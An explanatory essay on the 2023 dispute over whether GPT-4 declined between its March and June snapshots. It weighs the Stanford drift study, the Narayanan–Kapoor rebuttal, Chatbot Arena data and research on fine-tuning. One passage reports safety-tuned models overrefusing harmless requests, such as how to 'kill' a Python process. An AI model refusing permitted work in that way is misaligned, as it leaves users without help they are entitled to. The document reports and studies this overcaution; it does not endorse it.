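# The 2023 Dispute over Whether GPT-4 Was Getting Worse

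## GPT-4's March and June 2023 versions, and the complaints about them

OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, in March 2023. Subscribers used it through the ChatGPT website, and software developers built it into their own products. By May some of these users were complaining that it had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), posted on 18 July, compared the March and June versions of the model and found large differences between their answers. Many journalists and users took the paper as proof of a decline. A day later the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the paper showed a change in the model's behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt) but did not show a loss of capability (what it can do when given a suitable prompt). OpenAI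 denied having made GPT-4 "dumber", but acknowledged that a new version might do worse at some tasks.

### How a company changes a model it has already released

Developers train a chatbot in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict text and acquires most of its abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that pre-training the largest models takes months and costs so much that companies never repeat it. They call the result "a fancy autocomplete", which can continue a text but does not chat.

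Fine-tuning is further, much cheaper training that comes afterwards and shapes how the model responds. It makes the model answer questions instead of merely continuing them, and decline some requests. Because fine-tuning is cheap, a company can repeat it after release, and OpenAI had reasons to do so. One was a new feature called function calling, in which a developer describes to the model a function in their own software, such as one that looks up the weather. If a user then asks about the weather in Boston, the model should write a structured request with the city filled in, which the developer's software can carry out. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the company fine-tuned its June models to recognise when a question needs a function and to write the request in the right format. A company may also fine-tune a model again to use feedback from users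 or to stop it giving dangerous answers.

Training a model for one purpose can affect its other behavior. A model like GPT-4 may have hundreds of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and developers often cannot match a single parameter to a single trait. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, one of the paper's three authors, compared fine-tuning to gene editing because in both, a change meant for one purpose may have effects elsewhere. Such side effects could plausibly explain odd changes in GPT-4, but this remains a guess in any particular case because OpenAI did not publish the data it used.

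### Snapshots, aliases and the switch of June 2023

Developers reach GPT-4 through OpenAI's programming interface, or API. Their software sends a prompt along with the name of a model. A dated name, such as gpt-4-0314 (14 March 2023) or gpt-4-0613 (13 June 2023), refers to a snapshot, a fixed version of the model. The undated name gpt-4 is an alias, which OpenAI can point to a newer snapshot at any time. Developers "pin" the model by requesting a dated snapshot, so that they keep the same version when the alias changes.

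OpenAI announced gpt-4-0613 on 13 June 2023 and switched the gpt-4 alias to it on 27 June. From that day, software that requested gpt-4 received answers from the new model, even if its developer had changed no code. OpenAI called the aliases "the stable model names", although the models they referred to could change. Software that requested gpt-4-0314 continued to use the March model. OpenAI had planned to withdraw that model on 13 September 2023, but in July it extended support until at least 13 June 2024.

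This overlap made the study possible, because in the summer of 2023 anyone with access to both snapshots could put the same question to each and compare the answers. OpenAI's documentation listed gpt-4-0314 as retired by 26 March 2026, according to *gpt-4-0314* (2026), a page from CometAPI, a company that resells access to models. Anyone checking the comparison today has to rely on responses saved at the time, including those that Chen and colleagues released with their paper.

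The ChatGPT website was updated on a separate schedule from the API. In *ChatGPT GPT-4 Output got Faster and Worse?*, a discussion on OpenAI's own forum, users compared the website's "May 3", "May 12" and "May 24" versions and thought each was worse than the last. They could not tell from these labels whether OpenAI had changed the model, the software around it, or both. In the API, gpt-4 referred to the March snapshot until 27 June.

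So complaints about the website are weak evidence about the two API snapshots, and a comparison of the snapshots is weak evidence about the website. Few of those complaining could have compared the website with the API, because GPT-4 API access had a waiting list and OpenAI opened it to all existing paying customers only on 6 July 2023, as ITPro's *GPT-4 API is now generally available to paying customers* (2023) reported.

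### The complaints of May to July 2023

On 21 May Peter Yang, a product lead at the games company Roblox, tweeted that GPT-4 had become faster but that "the quality seems worse". In the tweet, which TechRadar quoted, he also wondered whether OpenAI was trying to save money. That month a user called behnamoh started a long thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, titled *Is it just me or GPT-4's quality has significantly deteriorated lately?* The user reported quicker answers with less depth and more bugs in the code. Readers eventually gave the thread 947 points.

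Most posts were short on detail, but not all. One user of the OpenAI forum posted a long exchange about the code for a website plugin, in which GPT-4 kept putting back mistakes that the user had just corrected. Others wrote that the model lost track of a conversation or forgot explicit instructions. On 12 July the complaints reached the wider press through Alistair Barr of Business Insider (2023), in *The world's most-powerful AI model suddenly got 'lazier' and 'dumber.'*

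Some users disagreed, though their accounts were also rough impressions. One participant in the forum discussion found the website worse but the API as good as ever. Another, in *GPT has been severely downgraded*, saw no decline in either, and reported that GPT-4's code in the Rust programming language now compiled at least 80% of the time, up from 10–20% a few weeks earlier.

The blogger Coagulopath, who had at first assumed that people were simply tiring of a new toy, ran a better test. Coagulopath had asked GPT-4 a set of questions in March, asked them again in June, and saw "a striking decline in quality". Saved answers are much better evidence than memory. But only one person judged these answers, and they came from the website, so the test is only weak evidence about the snapshots.

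Yang's tweet came more than three weeks before OpenAI announced gpt-4-0613 and five weeks before the alias moved, so the June switch in the API did not cause whatever people noticed in May. The website may already have been running an early form of the June model, but nobody outside OpenAI could know.

People still proposed explanations, most often that OpenAI was cutting costs. Sharon Zhou, who runs the AI startup Lamini, told Barr that she thought OpenAI was replacing one large model with several smaller ones that were cheaper to run. Engineers call this design, in which only part of the network processes any given input, a mixture of experts. Oren Etzioni, founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, also thought that OpenAI seemed to be trading some quality for lower cost, but stressed that the evidence was anecdotal. The extra speed fits this theory, but it would fit equally well if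 OpenAI had added more computers. The supposed leaks about GPT-4's design that circulated that week don't settle the question either, because if GPT-4 had been a mixture of experts since March, the design could not explain why it got worse in May.

Others blamed stricter safety training. Commenters on Hacker News cited a talk by a Microsoft researcher who had worked with GPT-4 before its release and had asked successive versions to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. By one commenter's account, the drawings improved for a while, then got worse once OpenAI began to focus on safety. If so, safety training can damage unrelated skills. But this happened before GPT-4's public release, and it does not show whether the same thing happened again in May or June.

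The remaining theory was that GPT-4 had not declined and its users had become harder to impress. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes widely about language models, thought it more likely that people were seeing more of the flaws "now that the novelty has worn off". VentureBeat reported that Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, had offered the same hypothesis a week earlier. Willison also thought OpenAI's lack of release notes might be the bigger story, since developers could not build dependable software on something that changed in undocumented ways.

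More than one of these theories could be true at once, and forum posts could not establish which were. In May, a commenter on Hacker News pointed out that a decline in ChatGPT would be hard to measure unless somebody had already been collecting its answers. That was true of the website, but OpenAI had in effect kept the old model available through the API for anyone who wanted to query it.

### The paper and the headlines

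Lingjiao Chen and James Zou of Stanford University and Matei Zaharia of the University of California, Berkeley did ask. They put the same questions to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and of GPT-3.5, its cheaper predecessor. Their paper covered several kinds of task, and GPT-4 improved on some of them, but two results in the July version (the paper as posted on 18 July) got most of the attention:

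- **Prime numbers.** The authors asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, that is, divisible only by itself and 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, or from 488 correct answers to 12.
- **Code.** The authors submitted GPT-4's solutions to LeetCode, a website of programming exercises with an automatic judge. They called a solution "directly executable" if the judge accepted it exactly as the model had written it. The share fell from 52% to 10%.

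The next day a Twitter user named Santiago summed up the paper as "GPT-4 is getting worse over time, not better", in a tweet that Digital Trends reproduced. He wrote that the evidence had been anecdotal until then, and added, "But now we know." DailyAI reported that the tweet had 5.4 million views.

News reports left out further details. In a Fortune story, *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering...*, Confino (2023) wrote that GPT-4 had correctly identified 17077 as prime 97.6% of the times it was asked. The percentage covers all 500 numbers, not repeated trials of 17077, which was the paper's worked example.

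The German broadcaster DW went further in *Is ChatGPT getting dumber?* (2023), telling readers that the study "backs up" users' complaints and that both models had got "substantially worse over time". Chen and colleagues had said this only about performance "on some tasks". DW's own article reports that GPT-3.5 went from 7.4% to 86.8% on the prime numbers, which is hard to reconcile with both models getting worse. Zou himself told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether either model was getting better or worse.

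### Which version of the paper?

Chen and colleagues first posted the paper on 18 July 2023 on arXiv, a server for papers that have not yet gone through peer review, and expanded it on 1 August and again on 31 October. Its summary no longer includes the 97.6% and 2.4% figures. The revised version has more tasks and tests GPT-4 on 1,000 numbers, half prime and half composite (not prime). On that larger set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The figures for directly executable code stayed at 52% and 10%, but Chen and colleagues also tested the code after removing the extra text around it, and 70% of the June snapshot's code passed.

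*Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, a shorter paper by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, later appeared at a workshop of NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference. It kept only the mathematics and the code. The full study appeared in the journal Harvard Data Science Review in 2024. Price (2024) reproduces its abstract in *How is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, a notice for librarians. Both papers' abstracts give the accuracy on prime numbers as 84% and 51%.

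Narayanan and Kapoor published their rebuttal on 19 July 2023, when only the July version of the paper existed. They objected that all 500 numbers were prime and that the paper did not evaluate whether the code was correct. The revised paper includes 500 composite numbers and a table of how much code passed after cleaning, so a reader who compares it with the rebuttal may well conclude, wrongly, that the two critics had not read the paper.

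In a comment under the rebuttal on AI Snake Oil (2023), the critics' newsletter, one reader quoted the sentence about 1,000 questions and objected that nothing in the paper suggested a test of primes alone. The quotation is accurate, but it comes from a version that the authors posted after the rebuttal, which lists the rebuttal among its references with an access date of 31 July. The reader also objected that the paper did test whether the code was correct. The change of version explains only part of this disagreement. The 70% that the reader cited is new in the revision, but LeetCode's judge was already running tests on the code in July.

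## The authors' case: the service changed under its users

Chen and colleagues made a narrower claim than the headlines suggested. They argued that the behaviour of the "same" service can change a great deal within a few months, that users cannot see when or how it changes, and that anyone who depends on it should keep testing it. Their stated goal was to show that large drift exists even on simple tasks, not to assess ChatGPT as a whole. Drift is a change over time in how a model service answers the same prompts. Zou told Confino that the paper's "main message" was that such drifts do happen.

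Drift mostly hurts people who build on these models. A developer finds a prompt that works, often after much trial and error, and writes software to read answers in a certain form. If the model changes, the prompt may stop working or the software may fail to read the answer. In VentureBeat's *Not just in your head*, Zou warned that a sudden change could "break your entire stack".

*Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) describes the same problem with a tool that asks a language model to write tests reproducing reported software bugs. The tool reproduced 164 bugs with the March snapshot of GPT-3.5 but only 72 with the June snapshot. The June model wrote whole test files, which the tool could not process because it expected a single test method. After the researchers reworded the prompt, the June model did about as well as the March one.

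OpenAI gave developers two weeks' notice of the June switch, which qualifies the complaint about secrecy, but it didn't tell them what would change beyond the features it advertised. Software pinned to the March model kept using that model, so the study's findings apply only to people who used the alias.

The authors did not accuse OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that Zaharia had confirmed this. Nor did the authors call GPT-4 worse overall, which Zou thought very hard to judge. In a talk later in 2023, transcribed in Fiddler AI's *AI Forward*, he listed the June model's failures and added, "That's not to say that the model overall is getting worse". But Zaharia's own tweet about the paper, which VentureBeat quoted, helped invite the misreading. It opened with the fall in performance on prime numbers and only afterwards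 mentioned that other tasks had "changed less".

### How the comparison worked

The authors sent every prompt to all four snapshots with the same settings. They left the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer can place before the user's message, at its default. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each next word, to 0.1. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most likely word, while higher settings give more varied text. At 0.1, answers are fairly repeatable, but two runs can still differ.

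Each task had one main measure, such as the share of correct answers or the share of questions the model agreed to answer. For every task, the authors also recorded response length in characters and how often the two snapshots gave different final answers to the same prompt.

This last measure can detect changes that barely affect the main score. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's score fell by only 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. If all of those changes were between right and wrong, the June snapshot got about 8% of the questions newly wrong and 4% newly right. A hospital that had checked the March model's answers one by one would have had to repeat the check for the June model.

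### What changed between March and June

The table gives the main results from the revised version, except those from the prime-number and code tests. A higher percentage is not always better, because the authors wanted the models to refuse the sensitive questions.

| Task | What the percentage counts | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting happy numbers (500 questions) | Correct answers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
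| Sensitive questions (100) | Direct answers | 21% | 5% | 2% to 8% |
| Opinion survey (1,506 questions) | Questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% | Up about 2 points |
| Multi-step questions through LangChain | Exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% | Down almost 9 points |
| Medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% | Down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact matches | About 25% | 27.4% | Up about 2 points, to 12.2% |

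A whole number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. But 4 is not, because it leads to 16, 37, 58, 89, 145, 42, 20 and then 4 again. Each question asked how many happy numbers lay within a short range, and the right answer was never more than four.

The authors used chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking the model to write out its reasoning before its answer. The March snapshot did so, and its responses averaged about 2,160 characters. The June snapshot gave just a number, usually 1, and its responses averaged 10 characters.

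The authors also asked the same questions without requesting any steps. The March snapshot then got 27.0% right and the June snapshot 32.0%, so almost the whole fall in the table comes from the June model skipping the steps when asked for them. For GPT-3.5, the effect of asking for steps changed in the opposite direction. It lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in March and raised it by 20.6 points in June, although some June responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

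**Sensitive and opinion questions.** The authors put together 100 questions that a model should not answer directly, and labelled every response by hand. GPT-4 answered fewer of them in June than in March. It also became more resistant to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Under one such prompt, it answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June. Its refusals also became much shorter. Confino reported that when asked to explain "why women are inferior", the March models said the question rested on a discriminatory idea, while the June models only apologised and declined. The authors concluded that the models may have become safer but explained their refusals less.

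The opinion questions came from public opinion polls, and Zou called them "fairly innocuous". One asked whether the United States would become more or less important in the world. The March snapshot of GPT-4 chose "less important", while the June snapshot replied that it had no personal opinions.

OpenAI may well have wanted GPT-4 to answer fewer opinion questions, and many people would prefer that a chatbot used by millions stay out of them. But a researcher using GPT-4 to study the opinions that language models express would have lost most of their data when the alias moved to a newer version. That makes the change a good example of drift, whether or not it is an improvement.

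LangChain is a popular software framework for building applications on language models. The authors used one of its ready-made programs, which has the model search Wikipedia and combine several facts to answer a question. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, by far its largest gain in the study, while GPT-3.5 got worse. More than 80% of each model's final answers changed.

**Visual puzzles.** Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares, from which the model has to work out a rule and apply it to a new grid. The authors gave GPT-4 the grids as arrays of numbers. Its score rose by about two percentage points, or some nine puzzles out of 467, which could easily be chance. The paper also gives incompatible figures for how many responses changed, fewer than 10% in the text and more than 60% in a caption.

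Chance is a wider problem, because the same snapshot can answer the same prompt differently each time. The authors report a check on this only for GPT-3.5 on the opinion survey. When they ran each snapshot twice, 2.8% of the March snapshot's opinions differed between runs, as did 7.0% of the June snapshot's. Between March and June, 27% differed, so most of that change was real. GPT-4's changes on happy numbers and opinion questions were large enough to be convincing without a repeat run. A repeat run would have helped a lot on the medical exam, where chance might explain some of the 12.2% of answers that changed.

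### Did GPT-4 stop following instructions?

The authors thought many of these changes happened because GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. It no longer reasoned step by step when asked, and no longer picked an option in a survey. They called this decline "one common factor behind the many behavior drifts" in the 2024 journal version's abstract, which Price reproduces.

Most existing tests cannot isolate instruction following, because a model may fail either by ignoring the instruction or by not knowing the subject. The authors therefore wrote instructions that require almost no knowledge. In one test, called answer extraction, GPT-4 had to answer a yes-or-no question about each of 200 scientific abstracts and put the answer in square brackets. The March snapshot complied 99.5% of the time and the June snapshot 0.5%. In another, the authors told the model not to say "sorry" or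 "as an AI model" when responding to the sensitive questions. Compliance fell from 74% in March to 19% in June.

They also tested simple commands singly and in pairs. On single commands, such as adding a comma to each word or capitalising each letter, the two snapshots differed by at most four points, and the June snapshot did better on one. On pairs, the June snapshot scored 24 points below the March snapshot when told to remove quotation marks and add commas, and 9.2 points below when told to add commas and capitalise. In one example, it tried to put a comma after every letter instead of every word.

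These results are less dramatic than the fall from 99.5% to 0.5% suggests. The authors report that the June snapshot did put its yes-or-no answers in square brackets, but failed because it capitalized the first letter of the word. In the prime-number test, they had asked for "[Yes]" or "[No]", with capitals. A developer whose software required lower case would have had a real problem, but could probably have fixed it with one line of code.

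The apology test has a different weakness. It used questions that GPT-4 is supposed to refuse, and the June snapshot had a new stock refusal that starts with "Sorry", so the test may have measured little more than this change in wording.

The LangChain result, by contrast, suggests that GPT-4 got better at following instructions. LangChain's prompt tells the model to put its response in a particular format so that the software can read it. In the authors' example, the older March snapshot correctly worked out that two politicians were both Democrats but ignored the format, so LangChain returned an error. The authors do not report how many of its failures were of this kind. But a model that got 86.6% on a medical exam is unlikely to have scored 1.2% on these questions because it didn't know the answers, so most of the improvement is probably in formatting.

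The June snapshot followed some instructions less often than its predecessor and others more often. This supports the authors' claim about drift better than it supports a general decline in instruction following. Which snapshot does better can also depend on the wording of the request. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) reports tests of both GPT-4 snapshots on detecting misinformation, using three versions of a prompt that included a worked example. The March snapshot scored 6.3 points higher with the first version and 2.4 points higher with the second, while the June snapshot scored 0.5 points higher with the third.

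Zou suggested in his talk that safety training might explain why GPT-4 had changed in this way. He and his colleagues could not retrain GPT-4, so they fine-tuned openly available models, including Meta's LLaMA, on examples of safe responses to dangerous requests. With more examples, the models produced less harmful text but also began refusing harmless requests. One would no longer explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. This makes it plausible that safety training had side effects in GPT-4 too, and it could account for the refusals in the opinion survey. It is much less clear how safety training would account for a capital letter or a missing chain of reasoning.

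### What people preferred in blind comparisons

The evidence so far comes from tasks that researchers chose. Chatbot Arena, a website run by the research organisation LMSYS, provides an outside check because its visitors choose the questions. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any question and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns which models they were. The organisers turn the votes into ratings, and the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

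In December 2023, LMSYS's blog post *Chatbot Arena* rated the March snapshot of GPT-4 at 1201 points and the June snapshot at 1152. The higher-rated model should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of contests, where d is the gap in points and a tie counts as half a win. With a 49-point gap, the March snapshot should win about 57% of its contests with the June one.

This mild preference gives some support to users who thought the older model was better, but it is far smaller than the drop on happy numbers. It also reflects which answers people liked, which may depend on length or refusals as much as on correctness. For GPT-3.5, LMSYS found almost no difference between the snapshots, with the June version ahead by 1112 to 1106.

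LMSYS called the GPT-4 gap surprising and offered three possible explanations:

- The people voting, or the questions they asked, may have changed around July 2023.
- The comparison may have been unfair, because LMSYS had retired the March snapshot after the June switch and it had never faced the models added later.
- Users may really have preferred the March snapshot.

To find out, LMSYS put the March snapshot back on the site, where voters could compare it with both the newer models and its own successor. After 1,000 new votes its performance was "still robust". By March 2024 the gap had narrowed but not closed. A table in Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* lists the March snapshot at 1185, from 33,499 votes, and the June snapshot at 1158, from 51,860. By the same formula, a model with a 27-point lead would win about 54% of contests.

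The second explanation looks weaker after that, because the March snapshot had by then been back on the site for months. The first may account for part of the original gap. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), written by a different group from the 2023 paper, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change. Visitors chose the stronger model more often in May 2023 than later that year. The March snapshot earned its early rating in that earlier period, which would have inflated the rating, although the early votes were few.

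The same study is relevant to the theory that GPT-4's users had simply become harder to please. Voters could not see which models they were judging. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. The share also rose when Zihan Chen and colleagues compared each voter only with their own earlier votes. Both GPT-4 snapshots were among the models, and the length of their answers hardly changed in over a year, which suggests that OpenAI kept them fixed.

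Some users could therefore have grown dissatisfied with a model that had not changed. But 92% of the study's votes date from 2024, so it is only indirect evidence about the complaints of May to July 2023. Rising standards also cannot explain why visitors preferred the March snapshot to the June one in direct comparisons, because each visitor judged both answers at the same time.

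## Narayanan and Kapoor's case: behaviour changed, ability did not

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor disputed what readers had concluded from the paper's raw results, not the raw results themselves. They argued that capabilities come from pre-training and that OpenAI's updates repeat only the fine-tuning, so we should expect GPT-4's behaviour to vary over time while its capabilities stay "largely the same". They thought the paper's results showed exactly this.

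Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model may score low on a task because it cannot do it, or because it can but did not do so for that particular prompt. They wrote that fine-tuning can "both elicit and suppress capabilities", so researchers must rule out suppression before concluding that a model has lost a capability.

The July version had only four tasks, and GPT-4 did worse on two of them, identifying prime numbers and writing code. Most of the rebuttal is about those two tasks.

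### A test with only one right answer

All 500 numbers in the July version were prime, so the right answer was always "yes" and GPT-4's accuracy was the share of questions to which it answered "yes". A program that always printed "yes" would have scored 100%. The fall from 97.6% to 2.4% could mean that GPT-4 had lost a mathematical skill, or equally that it had no such skill and had switched its usual answer from "yes" to "no".

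To tell these apart, Narayanan and Kapoor needed composite numbers. They randomly selected 500 numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, the original study's range, each the product of two primes. They left out numbers with a factor below 30 so that a model could not succeed through shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March snapshot of GPT-4 almost always answered that these numbers were prime, and the June snapshot almost always answered that they were composite. GPT-3.5 switched the opposite way. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were guessing and were "equally awful".

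Kapoor told Scientific American that OpenAI might have fine-tuned GPT-4 on fewer primes and more composites after March, which would have changed its default answer. He was speculating, since he had not seen the training data.

The critics also looked at GPT-4's written reasoning. In one example from the study's data, the March snapshot was asked whether 19997 is prime. It correctly said that it only needed to try prime divisors up to the square root, about 141, and listed them from 3 to 139. It then stated that none of them divides 19997, without showing any division. The answer is right, but GPT-4 could have written the same lines about a composite number of similar size.

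Narayanan and Kapoor called this pretending to run the algorithm. They admitted that the line between pretending and doing is unclear, but said that showing a remainder for each division would be clear evidence of reasoning. They also reproduced the paper's finding that the June snapshot skipped the steps. They thought this mattered little because the March snapshot's steps were not a real calculation either.

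### The authors add composite numbers

Chen and colleagues responded in the revised version by adding 500 composite numbers, drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this balanced set. The June snapshot scored 51.1% and labelled 98.7% of the numbers composite. (The paper prints 99.7%, but the two figures it adds come to 98.7%.) So the critics were right about June, but the March snapshot scored 84.0%, far better than guessing.

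The authors also asked the questions without requesting steps, and the March snapshot scored only 59.6%, so step-by-step prompting had added 24.4 points. For the June snapshot it added 0.1 points, from 51.0% to 51.1%. (The paper's text describes this as a small loss, but its table shows a small gain.) If the March snapshot's steps had contributed nothing to its answers, asking for them should not have raised its score by 24 points.

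GPT-3.5 shows how a change in behaviour can look like a change in ability. Its March snapshot tended to answer "No" first and reason afterwards. Its steps led to the correct conclusion that 17077 was prime, but the initial "No" had to be counted as its answer. The June snapshot reasoned first and answered "Yes".

The revised paper reprints the 19997 response as an example of correct reasoning. It also includes a second run of the same question, in which the March snapshot wrote out a quotient for each of the 33 odd primes up to 139. The whole-number part of every quotient is right, although several decimals are wrong. This is close to the evidence the critics had asked for.

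Another March response supports the critics. When asked whether 4323 is prime, GPT-4 wrote that dividing it by 3 gives 1441 "with a remainder" and that dividing it by 11 gives 393 with a remainder. Both divisions are exact, so GPT-4 had found two factors, but it concluded that the number was prime.

### Why the two teams disagreed

The teams used composites of very different difficulty. Neither published these counts, which are easy to check. There are 16,907 composites from 1,000 to 20,000. About 67.4% are even or divisible by 5, so the last digit is enough to identify them as composite. Only 906, or 5.4%, have no factor below 30, and the critics drew all their composites from this group.

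A crude method calls a number composite if its last digit is even or 5, and prime otherwise. It gets every prime right and, on average, 67.4% of random composites, so it should score about 83.7% on the balanced test set of half primes and half composites. The table compares this method with others and with GPT-4.

| Method | Primes right | Random composites right | Balanced set | Critics' composites right |
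|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Check the last digit | 100% | 67.4% | 83.7% | 0% |
| Check the last digit and divide by 3 | 100% | 82.4% | 91.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% | Almost none |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% | Almost all |

The two figures for GPT-4 on random composites come from subtraction, assuming that each snapshot did as well on the primes as it had in the July version.

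The March snapshot's 84.0% is almost exactly what the last-digit check would score, so it does not show real primality testing. The score does not prove that GPT-4 relied on last digits, but the paper's examples fit that explanation. The March snapshot correctly identified 16450, which is even, and 9175, which ends in 5, as composite, but it failed on 4323, whose smallest prime factor is 3.

The critics' test has the opposite weakness. A model that checks only the last digit would get every one of their numbers wrong, and so would a model that answers "prime" without checking anything. Their result therefore cannot show that the March snapshot merely guessed on easier numbers, and the snapshot's 84.0% score on the balanced set suggests that it did not.

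So the March snapshot could probably spot easy composites when asked to work step by step. The June snapshot did not do this when given the same prompt. Neither team reports trying other prompts to get it to write out the steps, so their results do not show whether it still had the ability.

### The code that the judge rejected

The explanation for the code result is simpler. The June snapshot usually put three backticks before and after its code. These marks make code appear in a box on a website, but they are an error in a Python program, so LeetCode's judge rejected the submission however good the code was. Narayanan pointed out that code that does not run immediately is not necessarily less correct, as SiliconANGLE's *Research paper suggests OpenAI's GPT-4 may have become less accurate* (2023) reported.

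A rescoring soon supported him. *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reproduces counts from a complaint on the page where Chen and colleagues had released their data. The judge had accepted 5 of the June snapshot's 50 solutions as written, and it accepted 35 once the extra text was removed. It accepted 26 of the March snapshot's 50 solutions with or without cleaning, because that snapshot had already returned only code, as instructed. Chen and colleagues report the same results in the revised version of their paper, as 70% for June and 52% for March.

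This suggests that GPT-4's code got better, but 50 problems are too few to establish an improvement. If two equally good models each attempted 50 problems like these, their scores would differ by nine or more by chance about one time in twelve, assuming independent results. The problems all came from LeetCode's "easy" category. Still, the rescoring makes a collapse in programming ability very unlikely.

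Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to say that the authors "don't evaluate the correctness of the code", because LeetCode's judge was already testing it in July. The March snapshot's 52% therefore measured correct code. Formatting failures hid whether the June snapshot's code was correct.

The authors replied that their prompt had asked for "the code only", and that ignoring this was "still a problematic change". They have a point, because a developer whose software runs GPT-4's code automatically needs only code, and may not quickly find out why the software has stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the additions as an attempt to be more helpful, which is also plausible, since the marks are useful to people reading the code on a website. But neither description implies a loss of programming skill. GPT-3.5's format also changed without a loss of skill. The share of its code that was directly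 executable fell from 22% to 2%, while the share that passed after cleaning rose slightly, from 46% to 48%.

### Does fine-tuning leave abilities intact?

Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to the two tests do not depend on a general theory of fine-tuning, but their expectation that GPT-4's capabilities would stay largely the same does. Other researchers have tested that theory.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after its original fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses people prefer. The base model, which had only gone through pre-training, averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, and the fine-tuned model averaged 74.0%. Scores on single exams changed much more. The score on AP Calculus BC, an exam for American school students, fell from 66.7% to 57.8%, while AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. But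 these are differences of four questions out of 45 and eight out of 60, so chance could explain much of them.

Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, did find a loss when they compared the released GPT-4 with the base model, which scored 3–5% higher on medical questions. On one part of an official practice test for the US medical licensing exam, the base model got 90.6% and the released model 84.8%. When the researchers put five sample questions with answers in the prompt, that gap shrank from almost six points to two, and the gap also shrank on the other five parts of the practice exams they used. So the released model still had some of the knowledge it seemed to have lost, but needed a better prompt to show it.

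Both comparisons are about the fine-tuning OpenAI did before releasing GPT-4, not the June update. More recent studies use models that researchers can train and inspect themselves.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on an artificial language with a known grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing text with the missing rules. But when those rules appeared in a prompt, the models could still interpret them and predict what came next. They lost this ability only after far longer fine-tuning.

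The time it takes to suppress a rule is inversely proportional to the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. The time it takes to erode the underlying knowledge is inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate makes suppression take twice as long and erosion four times as long. Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a model they had trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one. These models were much simpler than GPT-4, but if large commercial models work the same way, a light update would mostly hide abilities, and only heavy fine-tuning would remove them.

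Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, studied nearly 30 combinations of realistic models and training methods. They compared answers question by question, because an average can hide losses when newly right answers cancel out newly wrong ones, and they corrected for lucky guesses. They mostly found low to moderate forgetting, along with large gains in mathematics for some models. They warn that a measured loss may only mean that the test failed to elicit an ability the model still had. For example, some models specialised for code put their answers inside Python code, where the scoring software had trouble finding them. GPT-4's formatting marks caused a similar problem on LeetCode.

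The best evidence against the critics' premise comes from Thede, Winzeck and colleagues' *CapTrack* (2026). They further fine-tuned seven models, which companies had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, on legal or medical material. They separately measured what each model could do, what it did by default and how reliably it followed instructions. Default behaviour was among the things that changed most. For instance, after training on sample legal instructions and responses, the Llama and Gemma models' answers became more than a third less wordy. But their ability also fell, with scores for knowledge and skills dropping by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, mainly in mathematics and code. The Qwen models stayed stable. Training the models on people's preferences between pairs of answers did much less damage.

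Other studies also suggest that the damage depends on the method:

- Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 19 models fine-tuned on narrow tasks, three of which they had trained themselves. The models' scores on general abilities were 33.2 points lower on average than before fine-tuning, and many of the losses were in following instructions. One model, trained to estimate the nutrients in meals, gave a carbohydrate value for "Hello, world!"
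- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on worked examples lowered scores on six general benchmarks by 4–8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged.

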